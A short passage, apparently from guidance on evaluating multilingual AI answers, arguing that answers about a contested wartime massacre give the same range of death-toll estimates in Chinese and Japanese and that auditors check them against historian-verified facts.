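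The case for local adaptation is much weaker here than for tone. A Chinese answer that gives only the official figure and a Japanese answer that gives only the lowest estimates would both fit a local norm, but each would leave out what the reader most needs to understand the other country. The model should give the same range of estimates in both languages, explain who supports each figure and why they differ, and state in both that the killings took place. It can reasonably begin with the name and figure the reader knows from school.

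Answers can agree across languages and still be wrong, for example if they all present denial of the killings as one of two respectable opinions. The auditor should therefore mark them against a list of facts and estimates that historians from more than one country have checked, as well as against each other.
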